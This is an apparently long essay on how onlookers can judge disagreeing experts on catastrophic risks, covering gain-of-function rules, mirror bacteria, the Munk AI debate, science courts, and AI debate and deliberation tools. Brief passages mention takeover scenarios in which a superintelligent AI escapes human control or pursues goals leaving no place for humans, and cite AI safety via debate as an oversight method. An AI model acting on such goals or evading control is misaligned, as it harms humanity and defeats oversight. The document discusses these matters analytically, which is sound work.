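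The two sides also estimated the danger very differently. Marc Lipsitch, a founder of the Cambridge Working Group, and Tom Inglesby started with the recorded rate of infections in American high-containment laboratories, about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a wide outbreak, and got roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory worked on such a virus. Fouchier put the risk from his own laboratory at less than once in 33 billion years, lower by a factor of more than three million.

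Part of this gap exists because Fouchier was describing one unusually careful laboratory. But he also multiplied the protection he expected from several precautions, which is sound only if they fail independently, and a tired worker who skips one precaution may well skip another. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate looks more believable, though it rests on only four infections.

In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. NIH then paid a company, Gryphon Scientific, for a risk-benefit analysis, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon found that only a few kinds of experiment would add much to the danger from natural strains. Records of laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate absolute risks reliably, so the analysts mostly compared experiments with one another. These comparisons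 helped reviewers decide which experiments to examine most closely, but couldn't settle whether Lipsitch or Fouchier was closer to the truth. Kahneman's rules for adversarial collaboration require each side to say what result would change its mind, and neither side had done so in its founding statement.

A federal advisory board on biosecurity debated the analysis in public meetings. NIH had replaced 11 of the board's members in July 2014, and several former members had joined the Cambridge Working Group. In 2016 the board concluded that a small subset of experiments needed extra review before funding, and that some shouldn't be done at all, but it didn't name any. In December 2017 the government adopted a review process along these lines and ended the pause. The reviewers examined only three projects in the first few years, and did so in private, so outsiders had little chance to judge whether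 the process worked.

Members of the public could send comments to the board. One contributor to NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015) proposed red lines that included making Ebola spread by coughing and recreating extinct viruses. People in other countries had much less say, although an escaped virus could easily reach them. Third World Network's *Time for International Oversight of Research with Lab-Created Potentially Pandemic Influenza?* (2014) raised this concern, warning that a few laboratories, acting on their own initiative, could put the whole world at risk.

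### From review to prohibition

The Covid-19 pandemic made the dispute more bitter, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2024 the government extended special review to more experiments, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the new rules as narrower than a proposal from the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus but was disappointed that the public would get so little information about the risky projects.

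Those rules didn't last. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy. Agencies paused 40 projects that year, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis is an odd focus for a policy against pandemics, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

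*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research with seven kinds of outcome, including making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it escape a vaccine, and bringing back an extinct one. If a project only might have such an outcome, a single independent body must review it first. That body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which answers some complaints about secrecy. Universities must set up their own review committees, but they don't have to include local residents. The ban doesn't cover research that is entirely privately funded.

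An experiment falls under the ban only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and reviewers are supposed to weigh those consequences against any help it gives in developing medicines. Two honest reviewers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same project. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In September, after the ban, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommended that agencies adopt objective criteria.

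Scientists remain divided. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) supports strong oversight but thinks the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, praised the ban and the review of borderline cases. When Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in a newspaper that August, Wain-Hobson asked in *Headwinds and harm* (2026) for one example of a drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that the dangerous kind had helped to develop. The question is fair after fifteen years, though research can be valuable without leading directly to a product.

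### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because too many molecules would have to change at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

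Some biologists wanted to create mirror organisms. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis promoted the idea in their book *Regenesis*, partly because they thought mirror organisms would be safe because they couldn't interact with other life. In December 2024, Church was one of 38 scientists who argued in *Science* that nobody should create them.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that a mirror bacterium could enter an animal through a small wound or the gut, multiply unchecked and kill it. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to this one. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. Much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can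 live on those alone. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Adamala and colleagues considered safeguards such as making a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. This would help against accidents, but once one laboratory had built such a bacterium, another could remove the safeguard fairly easily. They recommended that nobody fund or permit work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They would allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

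The group included immunologists, ecologists, plant disease specialists and researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most say they were sceptical of the danger at first. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, their own analysis persuaded them, and they published a 299-page technical report so that others could check it. They also invited criticism. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* argued that people could avoid the threat only if they knew about it, although publicising a danger can also give people the idea of causing harm.

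Some critics thought the warning premature. The biochemist Andrew Ellington compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the discussion's focus on the dangers and also describes possible benefits. British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news. Adamala and colleagues answer that a mirror bacterium might not need any special way of infecting a host if the immune system let it grow. That seems plausible, but no one has tested it on a living mirror cell, and people who accept the argument would consider such a test too dangerous.

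The British government's Chief Scientific Adviser chaired an expert meeting on mirror life in January 2025. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports that meetings in Paris and Manchester followed that year, and that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September. Japanese synthetic biologists also held a symposium that month. The kz24.news report also mentions a 2026 warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers and a September conference in Singapore. In July 2026 the US government used a footnote to include mirror organisms in its funding ban.

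One side of the debate hosted some of these meetings. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on the Japanese discussions, contributors to the *Science* article set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose deputy director organised a series of international meetings on the subject. Critics took part as the fund's guests, though it may well have treated them fairly. Ordinary citizens have had little part in the debate so far. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) calls for a new agreement between science and society on the subject.

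Scientists also agree less than the list of endorsements suggests. 虎嗅网 reports that they are divided over banning the research at this stage. They also have to decide how far short of a living cell the research should stop. A mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins, could make useful drugs cheaper to produce, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium.

### Why did opinion move on mirror life?

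One possible explanation is that biologists share a causal model of mirror life. Hardly anyone disputes that immune systems depend on molecular shape, whereas the two sides of the gain-of-function dispute gave estimates of accident risk that differed by a factor of millions. But the experts on mirror life also lack data, and rely on a long theoretical argument of the kind that sceptics about AI risk distrust. Agreement on the basic chemistry may have made that argument easier to follow, though its later steps could still be wrong.

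Vested interests probably matter too. Many virologists' careers and grants depend on experiments the new policy may forbid, while few laboratories were working towards a mirror bacterium. Still, some people who signed the warning gave up an ambition of their own. The biologists at Asilomar accepted a pause even though they had a lot to lose from restrictions, but they then wrote rules that let most of their work continue.

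An explanation based on what would be lost by forgoing the research fits all three cases better. Scientists expected recombinant DNA to transform biology, so they chose containment over a ban. Adamala and colleagues expect mirror bacteria to offer few benefits that other methods couldn't provide. In the gain-of-function dispute, people disagree about the benefits.

In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) assessed mirror life using a framework they had developed for gain-of-function experiments, some of which they had defended. They concluded that mirror molecules were worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweighed the benefits. They were much more cautious about mirror organisms than about those gain-of-function experiments, despite using the same framework. This makes it less likely that opinions on mirror life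 merely reflect how cautious people are in general, although they are only two scientists.

Timing may have helped as well, because an early debate gives people more freedom to choose. The warning came at least a decade before anyone could build a mirror bacterium. James Smith, who signed it, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people estimate the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. Opponents of the bird flu experiments, by contrast, were objecting to work that laboratories had already done and wanted to continue. Early debate does not determine what people choose, however. Asilomar also came early, less than two years after the first recombinant DNA experiments had caused alarm, and it led to permission with safeguards.

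The way the scientists organised the debate could also explain part of the difference. Scientists who had hoped to make mirror bacteria examined the risks with biosafety specialists before taking a public position, whereas the virologists and their critics published rival statements and then waited for a contractor's report. However, anyone unconvinced by the mirror-life analysis could decline to sign. Nobody surveyed biologists before and after the warning, so how far opinion moved across the profession is unknown.

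Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially since nearly all of them predict more agreement about mirror life. A better test would be research that scientists could easily do without but had already spent heavily on. The mirror ribosome may provide another test. If it becomes valuable to drug companies, abstaining will mean giving up more, and more people will have an interest in going ahead, while the argument about immune systems stays the same.

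## How can an onlooker judge between experts who disagree?

Most people who will have to decide about mirror life or advanced AI can't check the science for themselves, so they have to choose which experts to believe. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem and asked whether a layperson can have good reason to trust one expert over another without first becoming an expert.

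The audience at a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 had to judge between experts who disagreed. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't.

### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can consider: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, how many other experts agree with each of them, and what third parties think of their competence.

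A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts each piece of the other's evidence and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters can give them without knowing much.

Counting unanswered points could have misled onlookers at the Toronto debate. Mitchell said that a superintelligent AI wouldn't misinterpret people's goals. According to a commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), Mitchell's opponents missed the chance to reply that such an AI might understand those goals and not care about them. That reply is standard in AI safety, so its absence from the debate was poor evidence that Mitchell's point had no answer.

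Counting experts can also mislead. Suppose an onlooker gives a claim even odds. An expert endorses it, and she endorses such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 40% of the time when they are false. Her endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. When a second expert agrees, the onlooker should multiply the odds again by

P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is false).

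If the second expert is equally reliable and reached his opinion independently, this ratio is 2, and the probability rises to 80%. If he repeats whatever the first expert says, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 67%. It also stays at 67% if he follows her only 40% of the time, as long as he does so equally often when she is right and when she is wrong, and a hundred such followers would not change it.

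Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a follower might add some evidence if he is good at choosing whom to follow, but an onlooker would need some way to know that he is. Goldman thinks counting experts is most useful when nearly all of them agree, as they do about the basic chemistry of mirror life. It is much less useful for judging the risk of extinction from AI, where eminent people disagree and many on each side have read the same arguments.

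Prizes and degrees show how third parties have judged an expert. They didn't distinguish the two sides in the Toronto debate. Bengio and LeCun, who were on opposite sides, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton, according to Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The award also recognised their work on how to make machines learn, which is only part of the knowledge needed to predict whether AI will end humanity.

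Onlookers can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than they can assess the arguments. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. According to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, LeCun called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He led AI research at Meta, a company that builds AI. But Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute and had helped lead a campaign for a moratorium on large language models, so he also had something to lose by changing his mind. Interests are a better guide when only one side has them, and they are hard to detect when a whole field shares the same bias.

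Goldman thinks track records may be an onlooker's best evidence for judging between experts. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. An onlooker can therefore confirm that someone is an expert without learning the expert's methods. Experts with good records can then vouch for others.

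Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, and in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on early questions had almost no link to their long-run fears. The speakers in Toronto made a few claims that onlookers could check sooner. According to another commenter on von Wendt's post, LeCun predicted that large language models would soon become obsolete. More than three years later, they are still central to the field. This is a reason to trust LeCun's technology forecasts less, but it is little evidence about his separate claim that people will keep AI under control.

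These sources clearly favour the astronomers on asteroids, but they give an onlooker no strong reason to choose either side on extinction from AI, so she shouldn't fully adopt either side's number. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that the worried group in the 2023 study is right to put the risk at 20%, and otherwise accepts the sceptics' 0.12%. Her estimate is then about 2%, which is far closer to the sceptics' figure in percentage points but more than fifteen times that figure. She needs a reason for the 10%, because otherwise anyone could raise her estimate by naming a large enough risk.

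### A court for scientific facts

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist, wanted an institution that would do some of this judging for onlookers. In 1967, he complained that the committees advising governments on science often had members with preconceived ideas and weren't accountable to the public. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes the alternative Kantrowitz developed over the next decade, which journalists named the science court.

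In a science court, advocates for each side would present their scientific case and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from a neighbouring discipline, who could follow the evidence but were less likely to have taken a position on it. They would publish findings of fact and leave the policy to others. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, uses nuclear power to illustrate this division. The judges could decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but not how many cancers a country should accept in return for electricity.

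In 1976, the Ford administration set up a task force, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member, to plan a trial. It added the useful requirement that the two sides first list the relevant facts they both accepted. The court's report would then contain the agreed facts, the judges' findings on disputed ones, and the questions there wasn't enough evidence to answer. That May, Physics Today (1976) reported that the task force hadn't yet chosen an issue or set a timetable.

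About 250 people discussed the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as its most famous critic but ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed a trial run, but within days Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities. People also proposed a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line in western Minnesota, but it never took place.

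The proposal faced other obstacles besides the change of president. Critics feared that a "supreme court" of science would silence dissenters, and the proposal's name added to that fear. Others said that anyone competent to judge a technical question would probably already have an opinion on it. Mazur noticed a more basic problem in the small trials he and Kantrowitz ran at universities. The side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side saw little to gain and had to be pushed. A company free to build a risky technology would have the same reason to stay away.

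The deepest objection came from the physicist Barry Casper, who argued that a court can't separate facts from values so cleanly, because someone has to choose which factual questions matter. A court on AI risk would probably reassure people if it asked whether existing systems can escape human control, and alarm them if it asked whether anyone can guarantee control over much more capable systems. Both questions are factual, but which one a person chooses depends partly on how much risk she thinks AI developers should be allowed to take.

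Mazur calls this objection a red herring and says the university trials never had serious trouble separating factual questions from decisions about what to do. Participants could ask whether chemicals leaking at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, had made residents ill, and didn't have to decide what to do for them. He seems right that people can answer a factual question separately once they have chosen it, but this doesn't answer Casper's point about who chooses the questions. Letting each side add questions to the list would help.

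In one trial, Mazur asked two scientists who thought that the fields around power lines were dangerous to list their factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable, so the two revised them, and the opponents found the new list much better. Both sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Across the trials, the experts usually disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected.

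The available data could not settle any of the disputes that remained. Mazur therefore concluded that the court didn't need judges, who would mostly have to report that the question had no answer yet. He would keep a referee to help the two sides list what they agree and disagree about, which would make the court more like an adversarial collaboration without the experiments. His evidence comes from a few trials run by supporters of the idea, but a court on extinction from AI would face the same lack of data, so its lists would probably be more useful than its verdict.

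### Mapping the premises

Mazur needed both sides to cooperate before he could make his lists. Koçak and colleagues worked from podcast interviews, so their method can compare speakers who have never met. They first posted it in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

Two language models separately break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and label each premise by type, such as a causal claim or a value judgement. A third model compares their answers with the source and makes the final decision. The models then check whether one person could consistently hold both an optimist's conclusion and a pessimist's. If not, they look for the premises that conflict.

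For example, Roman Yampolskiy argues that keeping a superintelligent AI safe forever would require extremely complex software that stays free of bugs for a century or more. The models add his unstated premise that nobody has ever maintained such software. An onlooker can then see that the argument depends heavily on whether safety requires perfect software or only the ability to recover from failures, which is also where he and LeCun disagree.

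In 82% of the pairs of opposed conclusions about existential risk, the two conclusions actually contradicted each other. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships, so many apparent opponents on those subjects were making claims that could both be true. In the arguments about existential risk, current facts made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up about 11% of the premises and 26% of the root disagreements. An onlooker who checks every fact in a debate about extinction may therefore find most of them correct and still not know whom to believe.

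The models also grouped arguments that relied on the same mechanism. Twelve speakers thought that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Ten saw no credible route to superintelligence in the near future. Treating these numbers as votes would be a mistake, because the twelve may all have learned the argument from the same few writers.

Koçak and colleagues don't judge whether any premise is true or any argument is sound, so a crank's argument could look as orderly on such a map as a virologist's. They also analyse only what people say in public, which may differ from what convinced them. The map would help onlookers know which questions to ask, but they would still need someone reliable to answer them.

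### What audience votes show

The Munk Debates, the Canadian series that held the Toronto debate, asked the audience to vote before and after. Beforehand, 67% agreed that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* counts this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell because the vote moved in their direction.

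The result deserves very little weight. von Wendt, who thinks AI poses a serious existential risk, reports that the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. If 300 did, chance alone could easily have moved the result by three points, even with a random sample of the audience.

Munk Debates (2023) also said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3% is the net change. If everyone voted both times, three people in every hundred could have switched sides, all towards LeCun and Mitchell, or 36 could have moved towards them while 33 moved the other way.

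The vote doesn't show which argument persuaded people, either. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible and that people would keep it under control, whereas Mitchell didn't expect it in the foreseeable future. Someone who found only one of them convincing would have voted the same way as someone who agreed with both. People who put the risk at 1% might reasonably have voted either way, since the motion didn't say how likely a disaster has to be to count as a threat.

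Even attentive listeners can misunderstand an expert. Von Wendt first reported that Bengio had put the existential risk at 10% to 50%. According to a reply apparently from Bengio, these figures were about superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

Kestin and Soares (2026) later surveyed people in a friendlier setting, before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people completed both surveys. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, and 96% thought reducing the risk should be a global priority.

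These people chose to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, so they probably don't represent the public or even Harvard. The question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and it assumed that nobody would restrain AI development. Both features would tend to make the estimate higher than a forecast of extinction alone under whatever policies governments adopt.

Even a perfectly run vote would measure how persuasive the speakers were. The Toronto audience would have heard the same speeches, and presumably voted the same way, whether or not AI will destroy humanity. By the rule for counting experts, a swing is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. To test whether swings meet this condition, researchers would have to hold many debates on questions with known answers and count how often the audience moves towards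 the truth.

### AI systems that argue both sides

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran an experiment of this kind with AI debaters, which argue opposite sides and leave the decision to a human judge. AI mediators, by contrast, draft statements that a divided group might accept.

The researchers recruited 68 judges from an initial pool of 650 people. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. They assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Each judge first said whether they thought a claim was true and how confident they were. Then, in the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, argued for opposite answers over three rounds and cited sources. The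 judge could question either side before giving a final answer.

In the comparison sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer assigned at random, so it was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows how often the judges were correct before and after.

| Judges | Two AI debaters | One AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
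| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate overall with debate than with a single adviser. Most of that difference came from the judges with mainstream views, who became less accurate after talking to a single adviser. Among the sceptical judges, debate's advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. When a judge started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge was still right at the end only 49% of the time.

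The judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with one adviser. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, so even after a debate the judges did only slightly better than that.

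The single adviser was a weak comparison because the researchers made it argue for false claims half the time. An honest adviser that explained the evidence on both sides might do as well as a debate, but the experiment didn't include one. The safer conclusion is that hearing an opponent protects people from a persuasive adviser who is wrong. The judges improved on their first answers by about seven points, but they were still wrong on nearly a third of the claims.

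*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of 369 people that judges' verdicts can shift for reasons unrelated to which side is right.

The claims about COVID-19 also had published evidence that both debaters could cite. No paper contains the answer to whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, so the side that tells the better story might win a debate about it. AI debaters seem more useful for narrower questions with a written record, such as how often workers in high-containment laboratories have caught the pathogens they study. An organiser could first test the debaters and judges on similar questions that experts have already settled.

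## What can public deliberation contribute?

Even if a science court or a pair of AI debaters could establish the exact size of a risk, a government would still have to decide whether to accept it. A research programme with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone would cause about 80,000 deaths on average. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so one person might accept that risk for a cure, while another would refuse any avoidable chance of extinction.

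Non-experts have little to add to most estimates of risk, as the public's poor scores on the 2022 tournament's questions suggest. But they know some things that experts need, such as whether their neighbours would obey an order to stay indoors. Experts have no similar advantage over the public in deciding what risk to accept, and the democratic argument for including everyone who bears a risk is also strongest for that decision.

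People can't say whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of its size, so judging a risk overlaps with estimating it. An organiser can partly get round this by asking a panel whether the programme should go ahead if the chance of extinction were 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. If nearly everyone refuses at 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), a dispute between experts who say 0.12% and experts who say 20% wouldn't affect the decision, because both figures are above the panel's limit. But the public's estimates of extinction risk changed enormously with the format of the question, and the limits they set might too.

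### Assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who study a public question and vote on recommendations. Organisers usually draw lots twice. For a British assembly on climate change in 2020, they wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. They then drew about 110 of the volunteers to match the population in age, education and other respects, including concern about climate change. This last criterion matters because people who volunteer for a climate assembly probably care more about the subject than most people do.

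Members first hear from experts and campaigners on different sides and question them. They then discuss the options in small groups, where a moderator tries to stop anyone from dominating, and finally vote. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such deliberative processes worldwide.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised a variant, the deliberative poll, in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the method. A random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small moderated groups and puts questions to competing experts. Everyone then answers the same survey again, so the organiser can measure how far opinion moved. Participants are under less pressure to compromise because they don't have to agree on a text. Mixed groups and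 balanced briefings should also reduce the risk of group polarisation.

Selecting participants by lot represents common opinions well but can miss rare ones. If 2% of the public holds a view, a random group of 100 has a 13% chance of including nobody who holds it. An organiser who wants a fair hearing for an unusual argument about extinction should therefore invite someone to present it.

### Two reactors in South Korea

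In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, whose risks the participants would have to live with. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against the reactors. His government paused construction and promised to respect the verdict of a citizen panel, 471 of whose members completed the process.

| | At the start | After presentations and study materials | After a three-day session |
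|---|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| Halt construction | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| Resume, among those who took a side | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |

Support for resuming construction rose by about 20 points, but the last row hardly changed. Overall, deliberation helped undecided people make up their minds, and they split in much the same way as those who had started with an opinion. Some people may have switched sides in both directions. The government let construction resume, against the president's original policy.

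Simulated citizens could not have replaced the panel. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave language models the survey records of real respondents and had them debate the same question. After an ordinary debate, 31% to 49% of the agents that took a side favoured resuming across the simulations, compared with 59% of the real panel. The verdict also depended on how the researchers ran the discussion. In a variant the paper calls restated debate, the range was 43% to 54%, and most of the simulated panels narrowly favoured resuming.

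### Deliberation about climate change and AI

In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people met online to discuss the climate crisis around the time of the UN summit in Glasgow. The organisers drew 100 locations at random, giving populous areas a higher chance, and asked local groups to find candidates in each location for a final draw. The assembly showed that organisers can run a lottery worldwide, but the governments at the summit had no obligation to respond.

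Deliberative polls provide better evidence about changes in opinion. Hewitt and colleagues used data from four large American polls, including one on climate and energy in 2021 with 962 participants and one on AI chatbots in 2023 with 393. Across 65 proposals, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This change is small and doesn't show which party moved closer to the truth.

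They then had 4,088 people talk to an AI chatbot, most of them about the same proposals and the rest about travel. People who discussed the proposals tended to move in the same direction as the poll participants had, but the gap between the parties didn't shrink. The chats averaged ten minutes, so the difference from the poll may come from the lack of time as much as the lack of human opponents.

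In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll about AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. During deliberation they became more open to the riskier uses, provided there were safeguards such as asking for the user's approval before completing an action. The announcement doesn't give the size of this shift. The result is still useful for judging acceptable risk, because companies can learn from it what they would have to do to make a use acceptable. But people couldn't opt out of a risk of extinction the way they can refuse an agent that handles their money.

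A month earlier, the same lab had polled 254 Americans about regulating AI that makes decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. The lab's report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, lists control groups totalling 340 people. Control groups let researchers separate the effects of deliberation from those of that month's news, which they couldn't do in the 2023 study of AI risk.

### Bridging algorithms

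Even a large assembly involves only a few hundred people. Bridging algorithms can handle input from thousands and identify statements that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known one runs Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes.

*Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the system's original name, sets out the model. It predicts whether user u will rate note n as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0):

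predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and iᵤ is how lenient the user is. The user's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint, and X publishes a note only if iₙ is high enough.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm learns users' viewpoints from their votes, without any data on their politics. If two people keep rating the same notes in opposite ways, the model fits the data best by giving them opposite viewpoints. It also penalises large values, more heavily for iₙ than for the viewpoint terms, so votes that viewpoint can explain add little to a note's iₙ.

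In a hypothetical example, ten people rate two proposals about laboratories that study dangerous viruses. Eight of them are worried about leaks and have a viewpoint of +1, while the other two are not worried and have a viewpoint of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example sets μ and everyone's leniency to zero and ignores the penalties.

| Proposal | Worried raters in favour | Other raters in favour | All raters | iₙ |
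|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close all such laboratories | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Publish every accident | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 0.875 |

In this simple case, iₙ is halfway between the approval rates of the two camps. A majority vote would rank the proposals equally, but the bridging algorithm ranks the proposal to publish accidents higher. It would still do so if the worried camp grew to 800 people who voted in the same proportions, so a camp can't win just by recruiting more members.

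*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares notes from before and after the platform replaced majority rule with this algorithm on 28 February 2022. Polarisation fell, but Russia had invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, so the volunteers were probably also rating notes on different subjects.

The method would be hard to use on a small panel. The data in *Birdwatch* came from 3,261 raters who had rated 38 notes each on average. Twenty experts would produce far too few ratings to reveal their viewpoints. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X places everyone on a single scale to avoid finding patterns in noise. A single scale seems too simple for the debate about AI, where some people fear extinction, some care most about biased hiring software, and others think both groups exaggerate.

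### The Habermas Machine

Bridging algorithms choose among statements people have already written, whereas the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in Britain, mostly with groups of about five people (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
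2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes in an election, and presents the leading statements for the participants to rank themselves.
4. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The system drafts revised versions, and the group ranks those too.

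Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so it is unclear how the machine would compare with professional mediators.

Agreement, measured as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question, rose by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge, so exposure to other views alone is unlikely to explain the result.

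The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. But participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

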